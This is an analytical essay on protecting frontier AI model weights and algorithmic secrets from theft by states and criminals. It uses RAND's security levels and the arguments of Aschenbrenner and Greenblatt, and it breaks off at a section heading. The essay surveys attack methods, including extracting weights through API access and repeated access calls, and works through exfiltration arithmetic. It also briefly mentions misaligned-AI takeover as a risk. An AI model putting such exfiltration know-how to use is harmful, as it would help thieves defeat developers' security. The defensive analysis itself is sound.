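# The security a superintelligence safety plan needs for model weights and algorithmic secrets

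## What can be stolen, by whom, and how protection is graded

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how that let a developer build better or cheaper models. Many plans for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every kind of intellectual work) rely on a cautious company or country staying ahead of its rivals and using the lead to make the technology safe. A rival that steals the weights or the secrets can shrink or eliminate that lead. Anyone who proposes such a plan therefore has to say how well the leader can protect both, and by when.

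### What goes into a model and what a thief can copy

Developers build a frontier model (one that matches or beats the best of its time) from compute, data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls these the "AI triad" and adds that all three depend on skilled people. In training, chips run the developer's algorithms over a very large dataset and adjust the model's numbers to improve its outputs. The weights are the final values of those numbers.

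The main targets for theft are a developer's methods and its finished model. A thief can copy either one while the owner keeps the original, and the owner may never find out. Training data are a less tempting target because developers often scrape them from public sources or buy them from commercial suppliers, and nobody can copy a data centre over a network.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) makes the case for guarding weights. A rival reproducing a model from scratch needs everything that went into it, including a training run that, on the estimates RAND cites, cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival with stolen weights needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and the computing power to run it. An attacker might infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost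 of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The defender's one natural advantage is the size of the weights. Frontier weights already ran to terabytes in 2024, and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the transfer of a short document.

Algorithmic secrets are harder to define than weights. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them algorithmic insights and defines them as novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some apply before or during training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others apply afterwards, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further.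 Others make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its answers without changing its weights. The definition excludes chips, raw data, the weights and anything already public.

Algorithmic progress halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. That is roughly a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a rival that obtained two years of progress it could not otherwise have had would get the equivalent of about nine times as many chips. This is a rough guide, since the rate is an average over a period when developers published much of their work, and few thefts would capture everything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a similar rate in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.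 He expected American developers to be years ahead by default, and estimated that their secrets, if they could keep them, would be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

A thief who takes model weights has a working model at once, with no further research, while one who takes algorithmic methods must still train a model but can apply the methods to every model it trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. An adversary that had learned the technique before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but it could have made any language model it trained far more usable, and the advantage would have compounded with each generation.

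A thief needs chips to use either stolen weights or a stolen training recipe, though in different amounts. A recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without them can sell it to someone who has them. Good methods reduce the need for hardware but don't remove it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained models that competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power. It reported spending $5.6 million on one final training run, but that figure excluded earlier research, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. For stolen weights, RAND's figure of half a cent is the right order of magnitude for a criminal who wants one copy to answer questions, but a state that wants many thousands of copies working around the clock needs data centres.

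The distinction between weights as a finished product and algorithmic secrets as the recipe also weakens as models improve. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would have done little for China. He worried most about the theft of a model that could do AI research, just before its owner began using it to speed up its own work. A thief with those weights, and the chips to run them at scale, could use the model to discover the methods the thief lacked. Even an ordinary model's weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build it.

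### What a lead is and how a developer would spend it

A developer's or country's lead in AI is the time its nearest rival would need to reach its present capability. That time depends on how far behind the rival is and how fast it is progressing. Stealing weights closes most of the capability gap at once. Stealing methods mainly speeds up the rival's progress. For example, a rival that doubles its speed cuts an eight-month lead to four months.

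A developer's lead over its competitors matters for safety because precautions take time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which competing firms differ in how quickly they could develop transformative AI if they took no precautions. Each firm can raise its chance of winning by cutting safety, which pushes the others to cut theirs. When the firms know one another's abilities, the winner's best choice of safety depends on the gap between the two most capable firms, and a wide gap lets it take more precautions.

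*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a simpler picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The capability frontier is the level of AI that an actor has developed or deployed so far, and the safety range is the level it could develop or deploy safely. General AI research raises the frontier, technical safety research raises the safety range, and development is safe as long as the frontier stays below the range. When tests show that the frontier is about to exceed the range, the actor has to hold back. The paper adds that a slower pace helps even before that point, because researchers have longer to study the AI systems at each level and use them for safety work before the next level arrives.

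A developer would use a lead to test its models, do alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend) and move more slowly through the most dangerous stage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Developers could all slow down together, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses as a game between two firms that each choose at every moment how fast to develop. Faster progress in safety research makes joint restraint easier to sustain, but both firms can remain in a race even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. A developer that cannot count on its rivals to slow down too needs a lead to slow down without being overtaken. Governments can reason the same way. *23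 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) includes measures to extend the American lead over China so as to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations.

The most detailed account of how a company might use a lead is a draft supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that mainly recommends that the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement covers a worse situation, in which there is no such agreement and one responsible company is between one and twelve months ahead. According to the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, an outside summary of the draft, the company keeps advancing until its AI systems could automate both AI research and safety research. It then stops raising their general capability and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough to take over managing further development.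 It keeps the rest of the lead so that those systems also have time to proceed carefully.

The pause comes late on purpose, since more capable systems get more safety work done per month. That timing makes theft especially damaging. Suppose the company is eight months ahead and plans to pause for six. If a rival copies the weights in the second month of the pause, it has the same model as soon as it can run it on its own chips, and the lead no longer covers about four months of planned safety work. The company can finish that work and risk being overtaken, or resume development with it unfinished. Even with the lead intact, the margin is thin. A takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of this plan, according to the draft itself.

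In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to two years allows a reasonable margin for getting safety right, whereas a lead of one to two months means an arms race with no such margin. These are judgements about how long safety work takes, which nobody knows, but they show roughly how much lost lead time would matter after a theft.

### Five classes of attacker

The protection a system needs depends on who might attack it, and attackers range from amateurs to foreign intelligence services. RAND sorts them into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. The team size, time and budget in each row below are roughly the most an attacker in that class would have. The last column uses RAND's wording for what a system at the matching security level does.

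| Class | Team | Duration | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1: "can likely thwart" them |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority targets | SL2: "can likely thwart most" |
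| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: "can likely thwart" them |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: "can likely thwart most" |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states put first | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" |

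The budgets understate what states can do because they cover a single operation, which an intelligence agency starts with tools, stolen access and trained staff it has already paid for. Operations in OC4 and OC5 also draw on legal cover and the power to intercept communications, which no criminal group can buy.

RAND groups insiders, meaning people with authorised access who steal or leak, with the criminal gangs in OC3 because a robust defence against either costs about the same. Insiders have far less money and skill than a gang but much better access. An employee who works for a foreign intelligence service is harder to defend against because a much larger operation supports them.

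The classes describe operations, and one country can run several kinds. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether an AI developer faces OC4 or OC5 therefore depends on how badly a government wants what the developer has. Aschenbrenner expected AI to become the first priority of every intelligence agency once governments grasped what was at stake, though he thought in 2024 that China's leaders had probably not grasped it yet. A plan that assumes a lead in superintelligence decides the future can hardly also assume that rivals will treat the developer as a routine target.

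### Five levels of protection

To build the levels, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It then assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level whose corresponding attackers could realistically use the method it blocks. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 has also met the requirements of SL1 and SL2. Strength in one area does not offset weakness in another. For example, excellent network security does not make up for a second, badly guarded copy of the weights.

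All this rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people for the 2024 report, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about the details of SL3 and the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

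That disagreement makes the wording in the last row of the table important. RAND says a system at SL3 or SL4 "can likely" stop the attackers its level is defined against. For SL5, it says only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system stops most of those attackers. RAND also wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not currently possible. The 2026 RAND report repeats the weaker wording, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt from the same year to turn the level into requirements for data centres, also describes a system that "could plausibly thwart" these attackers' operations.

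Even "likely" is weaker than it sounds, because the definitions attach no probability to it, and attackers can try repeatedly and need to succeed only once to steal the weights. If a system defeated 95 per cent of attempts, and each attempt were independent, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

RAND's 2024 report graded the protection of weights but not of methods. RAND focused on weights because they bring together everything expensive about a model, and because they are easier to guard than an architecture, which many engineers must know and any of them could carry out in their head. The report's scale became the common reference in the field, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could assume that most of the audience had read the report.

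Brass-Gershovich and colleagues filled that gap in July 2026. They kept the five attacker classes, consulted 20 experts and expanded the list of attack methods to 44, including drawing secrets out of people in conversation and reading them off a screen. Their report separates weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) from insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which cover algorithmic secrets. The insight levels build on the weight levels because a developer that wants to protect its methods must also protect the models that embody them.

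A developer can be at different levels on the two scales, so a claim to have reached "SL4" is incomplete unless the developer specifies the asset. The 2026 report gives the example of a company that pursues WSL4 but stays at ISL2 because it judges its weights to be the likelier target. Most standard operations by a foreign intelligence agency would then probably fail to get the weights, but the company would have no defence designed to stop a disgruntled researcher from taking its methods.

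## The argument that security must come before dangerous capability

The case for starting on security early has five premises:

1. The plan depends on a lead. A careful developer or country has to be far enough ahead that it can slow down and still be first.
2. Theft of the weights or the algorithmic secrets would remove most of that lead.
3. A top cyber power will make the theft a priority once its leaders see what is at stake.
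4. Defences below SL5 will probably fail against an operation with that priority.
5. SL5 takes years to build.

If all five hold, a developer has to start work on SL5 years before it has a model whose theft would be disastrous. A company that expects such a model at the end of 2028 and needs three years to reach SL5 should have started at the end of 2025. If it starts late, it can either carry on with a model it can't protect or use up its lead waiting for the defences to be ready.

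Premise 4 follows almost directly from RAND's definitions, since a theft that a top state makes a top priority is an OC5 operation, and only SL5 is meant to stop those. On premise 5, the SL5 standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues focuses on buildings, hardware and organisational abilities that developers must plan years in advance. Experts disagree about whether anyone can reach SL5 at all. Companies may not start in time without outside pressure. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a breach, and falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security.

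### Aschenbrenner's version

Aschenbrenner made this argument in Situational Awareness in June 2024. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research. He argued that this would let even a country that had been far behind start its own rapid self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. He thought China might skip every precaution, because a lead of a few months in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, and that the United States would then have to race too.

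On this view, a theft does damage even if the United States still wins, because its lead may shrink from one or two years to one or two months. The longer lead might allow an extra six months for alignment research in the middle of the process, and time to deal with any new weapons it produced.

Aschenbrenner also argued that secrets need this level of protection years before weights do. The weights worth guarding didn't exist yet, but developers were already working on the methods behind them, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data (AI-generated training data), and a method stolen in 2024 could still be useful in 2028. He guessed that American export controls made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese developers, so leaked methods that tripled efficiency would cancel out the controls. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* later put the extra cost at only about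 60 per cent, which would mean that such a leak more than cancelled out the controls.

Aschenbrenner argued that the weights did not need to be secure yet, but that work on securing them had to start immediately because he expected it to require new hardware, differently designed data centres and repeated trial and error. He cited a security expert who thought that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its first priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would reduce the probability to single digits. This is one unnamed person's estimate, so it adds little to what RAND's interviews had already found.

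### How the 2024 predictions have fared

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and Chinese companies now have the kind of model he had in mind. OpenAI announced o1, a model that uses reinforcement learning to reason at length, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. It is much less clear that a leak was responsible, because a follower can also rediscover a method, hire people who know it or train on the leader's outputs, and the public record doesn't show that espionage was decisive.

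Aschenbrenner also expected a few leading companies to pull far ahead of other countries and of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the leading companies had stopped publishing. So far this hasn't happened. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

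He did allow that the gap would not open if the secrets leaked immediately. The narrow gap therefore has at least two explanations. The secrets may have leaked, or they may never have been worth the 10 to 100 times as much computing power that he estimated. Average gaps between models can't distinguish these explanations.

His fear that China would outbuild the United States looks wrong so far. He was thinking mainly of electric power, which China can add quickly, but chips have constrained it more. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

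### Greenblatt's threshold

Aschenbrenner set his security deadline by working back from a guess that human-level AI might arrive around 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ties the deadline to how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants SL5 protection for the weights once the speed-up reaches tenfold, and soon afterwards for algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised internal use. A foreign government might, for example, use the developer's own chips and model for weapons research. Such an intruder doesn't need to move the weights, so a defence that only blocks large transfers won't stop it.

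Greenblatt sets a more definite standard than RAND's "could plausibly". Under his standard, a Chinese operation ranking among the country's top three cyberattacks of the year would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to get the weights within two years. He thinks developers may need even stronger security soon afterwards, because a rival might put unprecedented effort into stealing the weights.

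A tenfold speed-up can refer to software progress or to research labour. If software progress runs at ten times its historical pace of about threefold a year, a month's secrets would be worth about as much as having 2.5 times as many chips (3^(10/12) ≈ 2.5). If AI only multiplies research labour by ten, progress speeds up by less, because experiments still take chips and time. Greenblatt grants that full protection against states might then not be the top priority, but he would still want SL5.

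Greenblatt puts weights before secrets, the reverse of Aschenbrenner's order, largely because the two have different worries. Aschenbrenner was concerned with the lasting value of methods that developers discover early, while Greenblatt asks when losing the model itself becomes intolerable. Whichever order is right, there is a good reason to start on secrets early, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which, according to RAND, makes them far harder to contain than weights.

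AI was well short of a tenfold speed-up in mid-2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI doubled the speed of coding, and 1.04 times is roughly the lowest figure it treats as plausible. It also cites an internal Anthropic survey from April, in which the average was fourfold, and a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7-fold for AI research labour. These figures measure different things, and people's reports of their own productivity are weak evidence.

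The update's simple forecasting model assumes that the speed-up in coding, minus one, grows exponentially. If research labour followed the same rule, Greenblatt's figure would have to rise from 0.7 above normal to 9 above normal to reach the threshold, which takes a little under four doublings. If it doubled every six months (an illustrative number), AI would cross the threshold in less than two years. A developer that started now and needed three years to build SL5 would finish more than a year after that.

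### Whether there is a lead to lose

If Chinese models are only seven months behind, there may not be much left to steal. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire similarly puts the gap at six to eight months. He cites a joint American and British government assessment that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. Seven months is well short of the one to two years that Aschenbrenner thought would give a reasonable margin.

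Even a short lead is useful. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* argues that a seven-month lead is worth having because it gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences before others have the same capabilities. A developer with a seven-month lead also has less time to spare than one with a two-year lead, so losing five months does it more harm.

The measured gap is also a less reliable guide than it seems to how close a rival would be at the dangerous stage. Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. According to a 2026 analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, this gets around the protection of weights entirely, because developers can make faster gains from a rival's responses than they would independently. But distillation requires access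 to the model, and McGuire notes that it recovers only part of the training process. If a developer kept its most capable model for internal use, rivals could not distill it, and the developer's lead would probably grow unless someone stole the weights.

Some recent evidence supports this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who say the Chinese company Z.AI missed a planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective.

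A more serious problem for premise 1 is that the leader's nearest rival may be in the same country. AI Futures Project thinks all the big American and Chinese companies are within about a year of one another, partly because ideas leak between them easily. Even if a company one month ahead of an American competitor keeps Chinese spies out, it can't pause for nine months and stay ahead unless that competitor also slows down, by agreement or by government order. Good security is therefore necessary for a plan of this kind but nowhere near sufficient. The argument is much weaker for a plan that relies on an agreement between governments and needs no lead.

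### What a thief with few chips could do

China is short of the chips it would need to run stolen weights at scale. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and falling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

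Chinese companies have also worked around the shortage by renting chips abroad, but an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large-scale Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, rather than six months, if it loses all its overseas computing.

Chips limit research as well as the number of users a model can serve. The AI Futures Project modelled a research workforce a thousand times larger than today's, all as productive as the best human researchers, and found that progress would be only 25 times faster because the extra researchers would be waiting for chips to test their ideas. In the project's AI 2027 scenario, China steals both weights and secrets and still lags by three to six months.

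Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, adds that the value of stolen weights depends on where a model's ability comes from. Developers can improve results by using more computing power each time the model works on a problem. If that use rises a hundredfold while training stays about the same size, running the model becomes the main cost, and a thief still has to pay it. The same chips can also run only a hundredth as many copies.

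This is a good objection to the idea that theft makes the thief an equal, but it doesn't show that the lead would survive. America's advantage in chips is smaller between projects than between countries, because American chips are divided among many companies. AI Futures Project expected China to concentrate two-thirds of its chips in one national effort, while the leading American project had 15 to 20 per cent of the world total. With Epoch AI's figure of 10 per cent for China, the national effort would have about 7 per cent, and the American project would have only two or three times as many chips.

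A rival with far fewer chips than the leader could still do a lot of AI research. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei that the chips used to train a frontier model can run millions of copies of it. For every million copies the leader runs, a rival with a fifth of the chips could run 200,000. With the hundredfold increase in compute needed per copy that Ord discusses, the leader could run 10,000 copies and the rival 2,000. Those 2,000 AI researchers, working without rest, would still be equivalent to a large research department.

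Some uses need very few copies. Ord makes an exception for someone who wants help with only a few tasks, such as acquiring a chemical or biological weapon, because higher spending per task may make more models dangerous in that person's hands. A thief could also distil the stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* predicts that Chinese developers will use distillation to get around the chip controls. A distilled model usually loses some ability, so it would help more with military and commercial use than with frontier research.

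### Whether stolen weights go stale

A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft while its owner builds better ones. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks the weights alone give a thief little insight into how to build the next model. He also doubts the weights are worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. On Epoch AI's figures, a thief who stole a newly released model would have its capabilities about four months before a comparable open-weight model could be downloaded for free.

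Banerjee sees much more value in an unreleased model that its owner is using for research. If such a model makes AI research five times as fast, a thief who can run it at scale gets a similar speedup. The thief can then use the model to help build its successor, and no longer depends on the stolen version staying current.

The objection also assumes that the leader keeps advancing. In the plans at issue, the leader pauses for several months, and the stolen model remains the best in the world during that time. Some people thought the United States would stay ahead by being faster, but Aschenbrenner answered that caution might slow China down less. He added that thieves could also come from Russia, Iran or North Korea, and a lead over China would not stop those countries from using what they stole.

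### An illustrative theft

As an illustration, suppose a developer is nine months ahead of a rival that has a fifth as many chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall behind by about that much. The rival steals the developer's new model, which can automate AI research, and gets it running in two months. Without the theft, the rival would have needed nine months to build an equally capable model.

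If the leader pauses on the day of the theft, the rival has the same model after two months instead of nine, so the leader loses seven months of safety work. The chip ratio doesn't change this as long as the rival can run the model, because the rival has no research to do before it catches up.

If the leader keeps going, chips matter a great deal. By the time the rival has the model running, the leader is two months further ahead. If the rival does research at a fraction *s* of the leader's speed, it then needs 2/*s* months to reach the point the leader has already reached.

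How *s* depends on chips is uncertain. It could be proportional to them, since automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips. It could also fall more slowly than the chip ratio, for example with its square root, if extra copies of the researchers mostly duplicate one another's work.

| Rival's chips as a share of the leader's | Lead left if speed follows the square root | Lead left if speed is proportional |
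|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 months | 2 months |
| One half | 2.8 months | 4 months |
| One fifth | 4.5 months | 10 months |
| One tenth | 6.3 months | 20 months |

With a fifth of the chips, the rival is 4.5 to 10 months behind. The theft shortens the lead by seven months in every row of the table. Even a ten-month lead, which is longer than the original one, would have been 17 months without the theft, because the rival would still have been seven months away from having the model. A longer deployment time helps the leader. If the rival needs four months to get the model running, every figure in the table doubles and the loss falls to five months.

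The figures in the table don't depend on the speed of progress, as long as AI speeds up both sides by the same factor. But faster progress makes the same number of months a larger gap in ability. At the ordinary pace, the leader is two months of progress ahead when the rival's copy starts running. At ten times that pace, it is 20 months of ordinary progress ahead, though the rival still closes the gap in 4.5 to 10 months.

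However, the leader gets this lead by racing. Suppose it develops for one more month after the theft and then pauses. The pause can last 1 + 1/*s* months before the rival catches up. For a rival with a fifth of the chips, that is 3.2 to 6 months, which is much better than two. But if AI has made progress ten times as fast, the extra month takes the leader ten months of ordinary progress past the point where it had planned to stop and check its systems. A large advantage in chips can therefore recover some of the time for safety work, but the leader has to do that work on more dangerous models.

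All this assumes a single theft. A rival that keeps its access can steal each new model as it appears and stay about two months behind, no matter how few chips it has for research.

### When the rival sees the stakes

A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence won't spend a billion dollars on stealing it. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, warned Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on having the most advanced models. He noted that China's internet controls keep American AI services out, and that Chinese companies lead in open models, which undercut American ones on price. A government that is content with capable, cheaper models that rank second has less reason to risk an extraordinary operation to steal the best ones.

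The behaviour of Chinese companies is some evidence to the contrary. According to McGuire, the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it had illicitly obtained from American developers. Companies that go to such lengths clearly want to be close to the frontier. But this doesn't show that the Chinese government would make stealing weights one of its few top-priority operations, and outsiders are unlikely to learn of such a decision when it is made.

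That uncertainty weakens premise 3 as a forecast but does little to postpone the deadline. A model that visibly speeds up AI research is the evidence most likely to change a sceptical government's mind, so the rival may be convinced at about the time the weights become most valuable. It could learn even earlier by spying. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers might come to know more about unreleased American models than American national security leaders do.

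Attackers can also react much faster than developers. An intelligence agency can turn its existing staff and tools on a new target within months, while a developer that waits for signs of such an effort before improving its security still needs years of construction and hiring.

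## What it takes to protect model weights

Weights are easier to defend than methods because they form a single huge file, which a developer can keep in a few closely watched places. Most people who work with a model need only its answers, so a developer can also have its staff work through software that lets them run the model, or even train it further, without giving them a file they could copy.

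### How attackers get in

In 2024, RAND sorted 38 attack methods into nine categories and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of the methods on real systems. Each category below has one case from RAND's report.

| Category | Methods | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attackers got into the password manager LastPass through media software on an employee's home computer. A fix for the flaw had been out for more than two years. |
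| Stealing or guessing credentials | 4 | A hacker broke into Uber in 2022 by deceiving staff, and got past its second login check the same way. |
| Undermining the access controls | 4 | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened its products. |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data, including passwords and keys. |
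| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Researchers extracted part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Over 15 years, 17 families of malware used USB devices to reach computers with no network connection. |
| Physical access | 7 | Thieves posing as overnight cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a Japanese bank in London. |
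| Supply chain | 3 | Thieves reached customer data at the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade. |

Experts scored each attack method from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 security. The attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about the three weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed much more about spies, break-ins, supply chains and what the strongest states can do. Their opinions on whether someone could work out a model's weights from its answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

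Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against those eight. State attackers may also have a large stock of zero-days, software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to report them to the state first, so RAND expects the Chinese government to learn of most flaws found in China before anyone fixes them.

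The scores may well be too low for the top classes, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks by top states they knew of had never become public.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 add

At SL3, a developer sharply reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, with a limit on the output. At most 50 should work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy them. The developer also checks employees' backgrounds and hires an elite outside team to attack its systems using real staff credentials.

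At SL4, a developer builds its most important defences into hardware rather than relying on software. The developer keeps the weights on dedicated machines, bans phones and laptops nearby, and encrypts the weights even while chips are using them. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these requirements.

At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, except when the model is serving customers. Nobody enters unsupervised, only a few extremely reliable suppliers qualify, and executives get personal protection.

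The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it would still hold after every other layer had failed. If an attacker had an even chance of beating each layer, one attempt in four would get through two layers and one in 256 would get through eight. Real layers are rarely that independent, because they share chips, suppliers and administrators, and a flaw in something they share can defeat several layers at once.

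### Keeping few copies

A developer can't guard copies of the weights that it has forgotten about. Training leaves behind snapshots of the unfinished model, and researchers make temporary copies they never delete. Attackers once got Uber's user data from backups on a less secure system. At SL3, RAND recommends that developers keep weights in a few centrally managed places where staff can't copy them freely.

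The software that gives staff access to the weights can leak them too. Even if a function returns only one weight per call, a thief can call it repeatedly until it has returned them all. An engineer who can choose how to score the model's outputs can work out the weights from the scores.

These restrictions hinder safety research. Many popular tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, don't meet RAND's conditions because they need full access to the weights. Researchers could use them in a sealed room with no outside connections, but that costs more and is harder to do at scale. A developer that plans to use its lead for safety work would have to account for the added cost and difficulty.

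### Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a data centre in a given time. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who has beaten every other defence would still need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to get a 2-terabyte file out.

The thief can do much better by taking less data. If the developer stores each weight as a 16-bit number, rounding it to 4 bits cuts the data to a quarter, and the model will still perform decently. Many models are also mixtures of experts, in which only some parts of the network process any given input. RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous abilities.

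| What the thief takes | Data | Limit per day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 2,000 GB | 1 GB | 2,000 days |
| A 4-bit copy | 500 GB | 1 GB | 500 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 125 GB | 1 GB | 125 days |
| A 4-bit copy of a model one-tenth the size | 50 GB | 1 GB | 50 days |
| The whole file | 2,000 GB | 10 GB | 200 days |
| A 4-bit copy | 500 GB | 10 GB | 50 days |

A limit of one gigabyte a day is therefore too loose for a plan with a six-month pause, since a thief could remove a useful part of the model in about four months. RAND's tighter limit for SL4 allows all connections together to carry out about 5 per cent of the weights' size in a year, which for a 2-terabyte model is 100 gigabytes, or roughly 270 megabytes a day. At that rate, stealing the 4-bit copy would take five years, and stealing a quarter of it would take 15 months. RAND also advises developers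 to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size, which would lower the limit to 27 megabytes a day.

The right limit depends on how long the weights will be worth stealing. Greenblatt's standard, for example, is that an attack should probably fail for two years. To keep even the 125-gigabyte partial copy from getting out in that time, the developer would need a limit of about 170 megabytes a day.

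Limiting each person's output isn't enough. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher is allowed 1 gigabyte of output a month, and there are perhaps 50 accounts. A single corrupt researcher would need more than 40 years to remove the 4-bit copy, but a thief who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in ten months.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about egress limits. Some thought developers could adopt them with little disruption to legitimate work, while others thought they would be both ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first group as long as the model is large and its useful output is small. But a network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, and it can't stop small secrets from leaking, such as a 256-bit encryption key, which is only 32 bytes long. A thief who gets the key out and finds an encrypted backup of the model elsewhere can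 decrypt the whole model.

### Encrypting weights while chips use them

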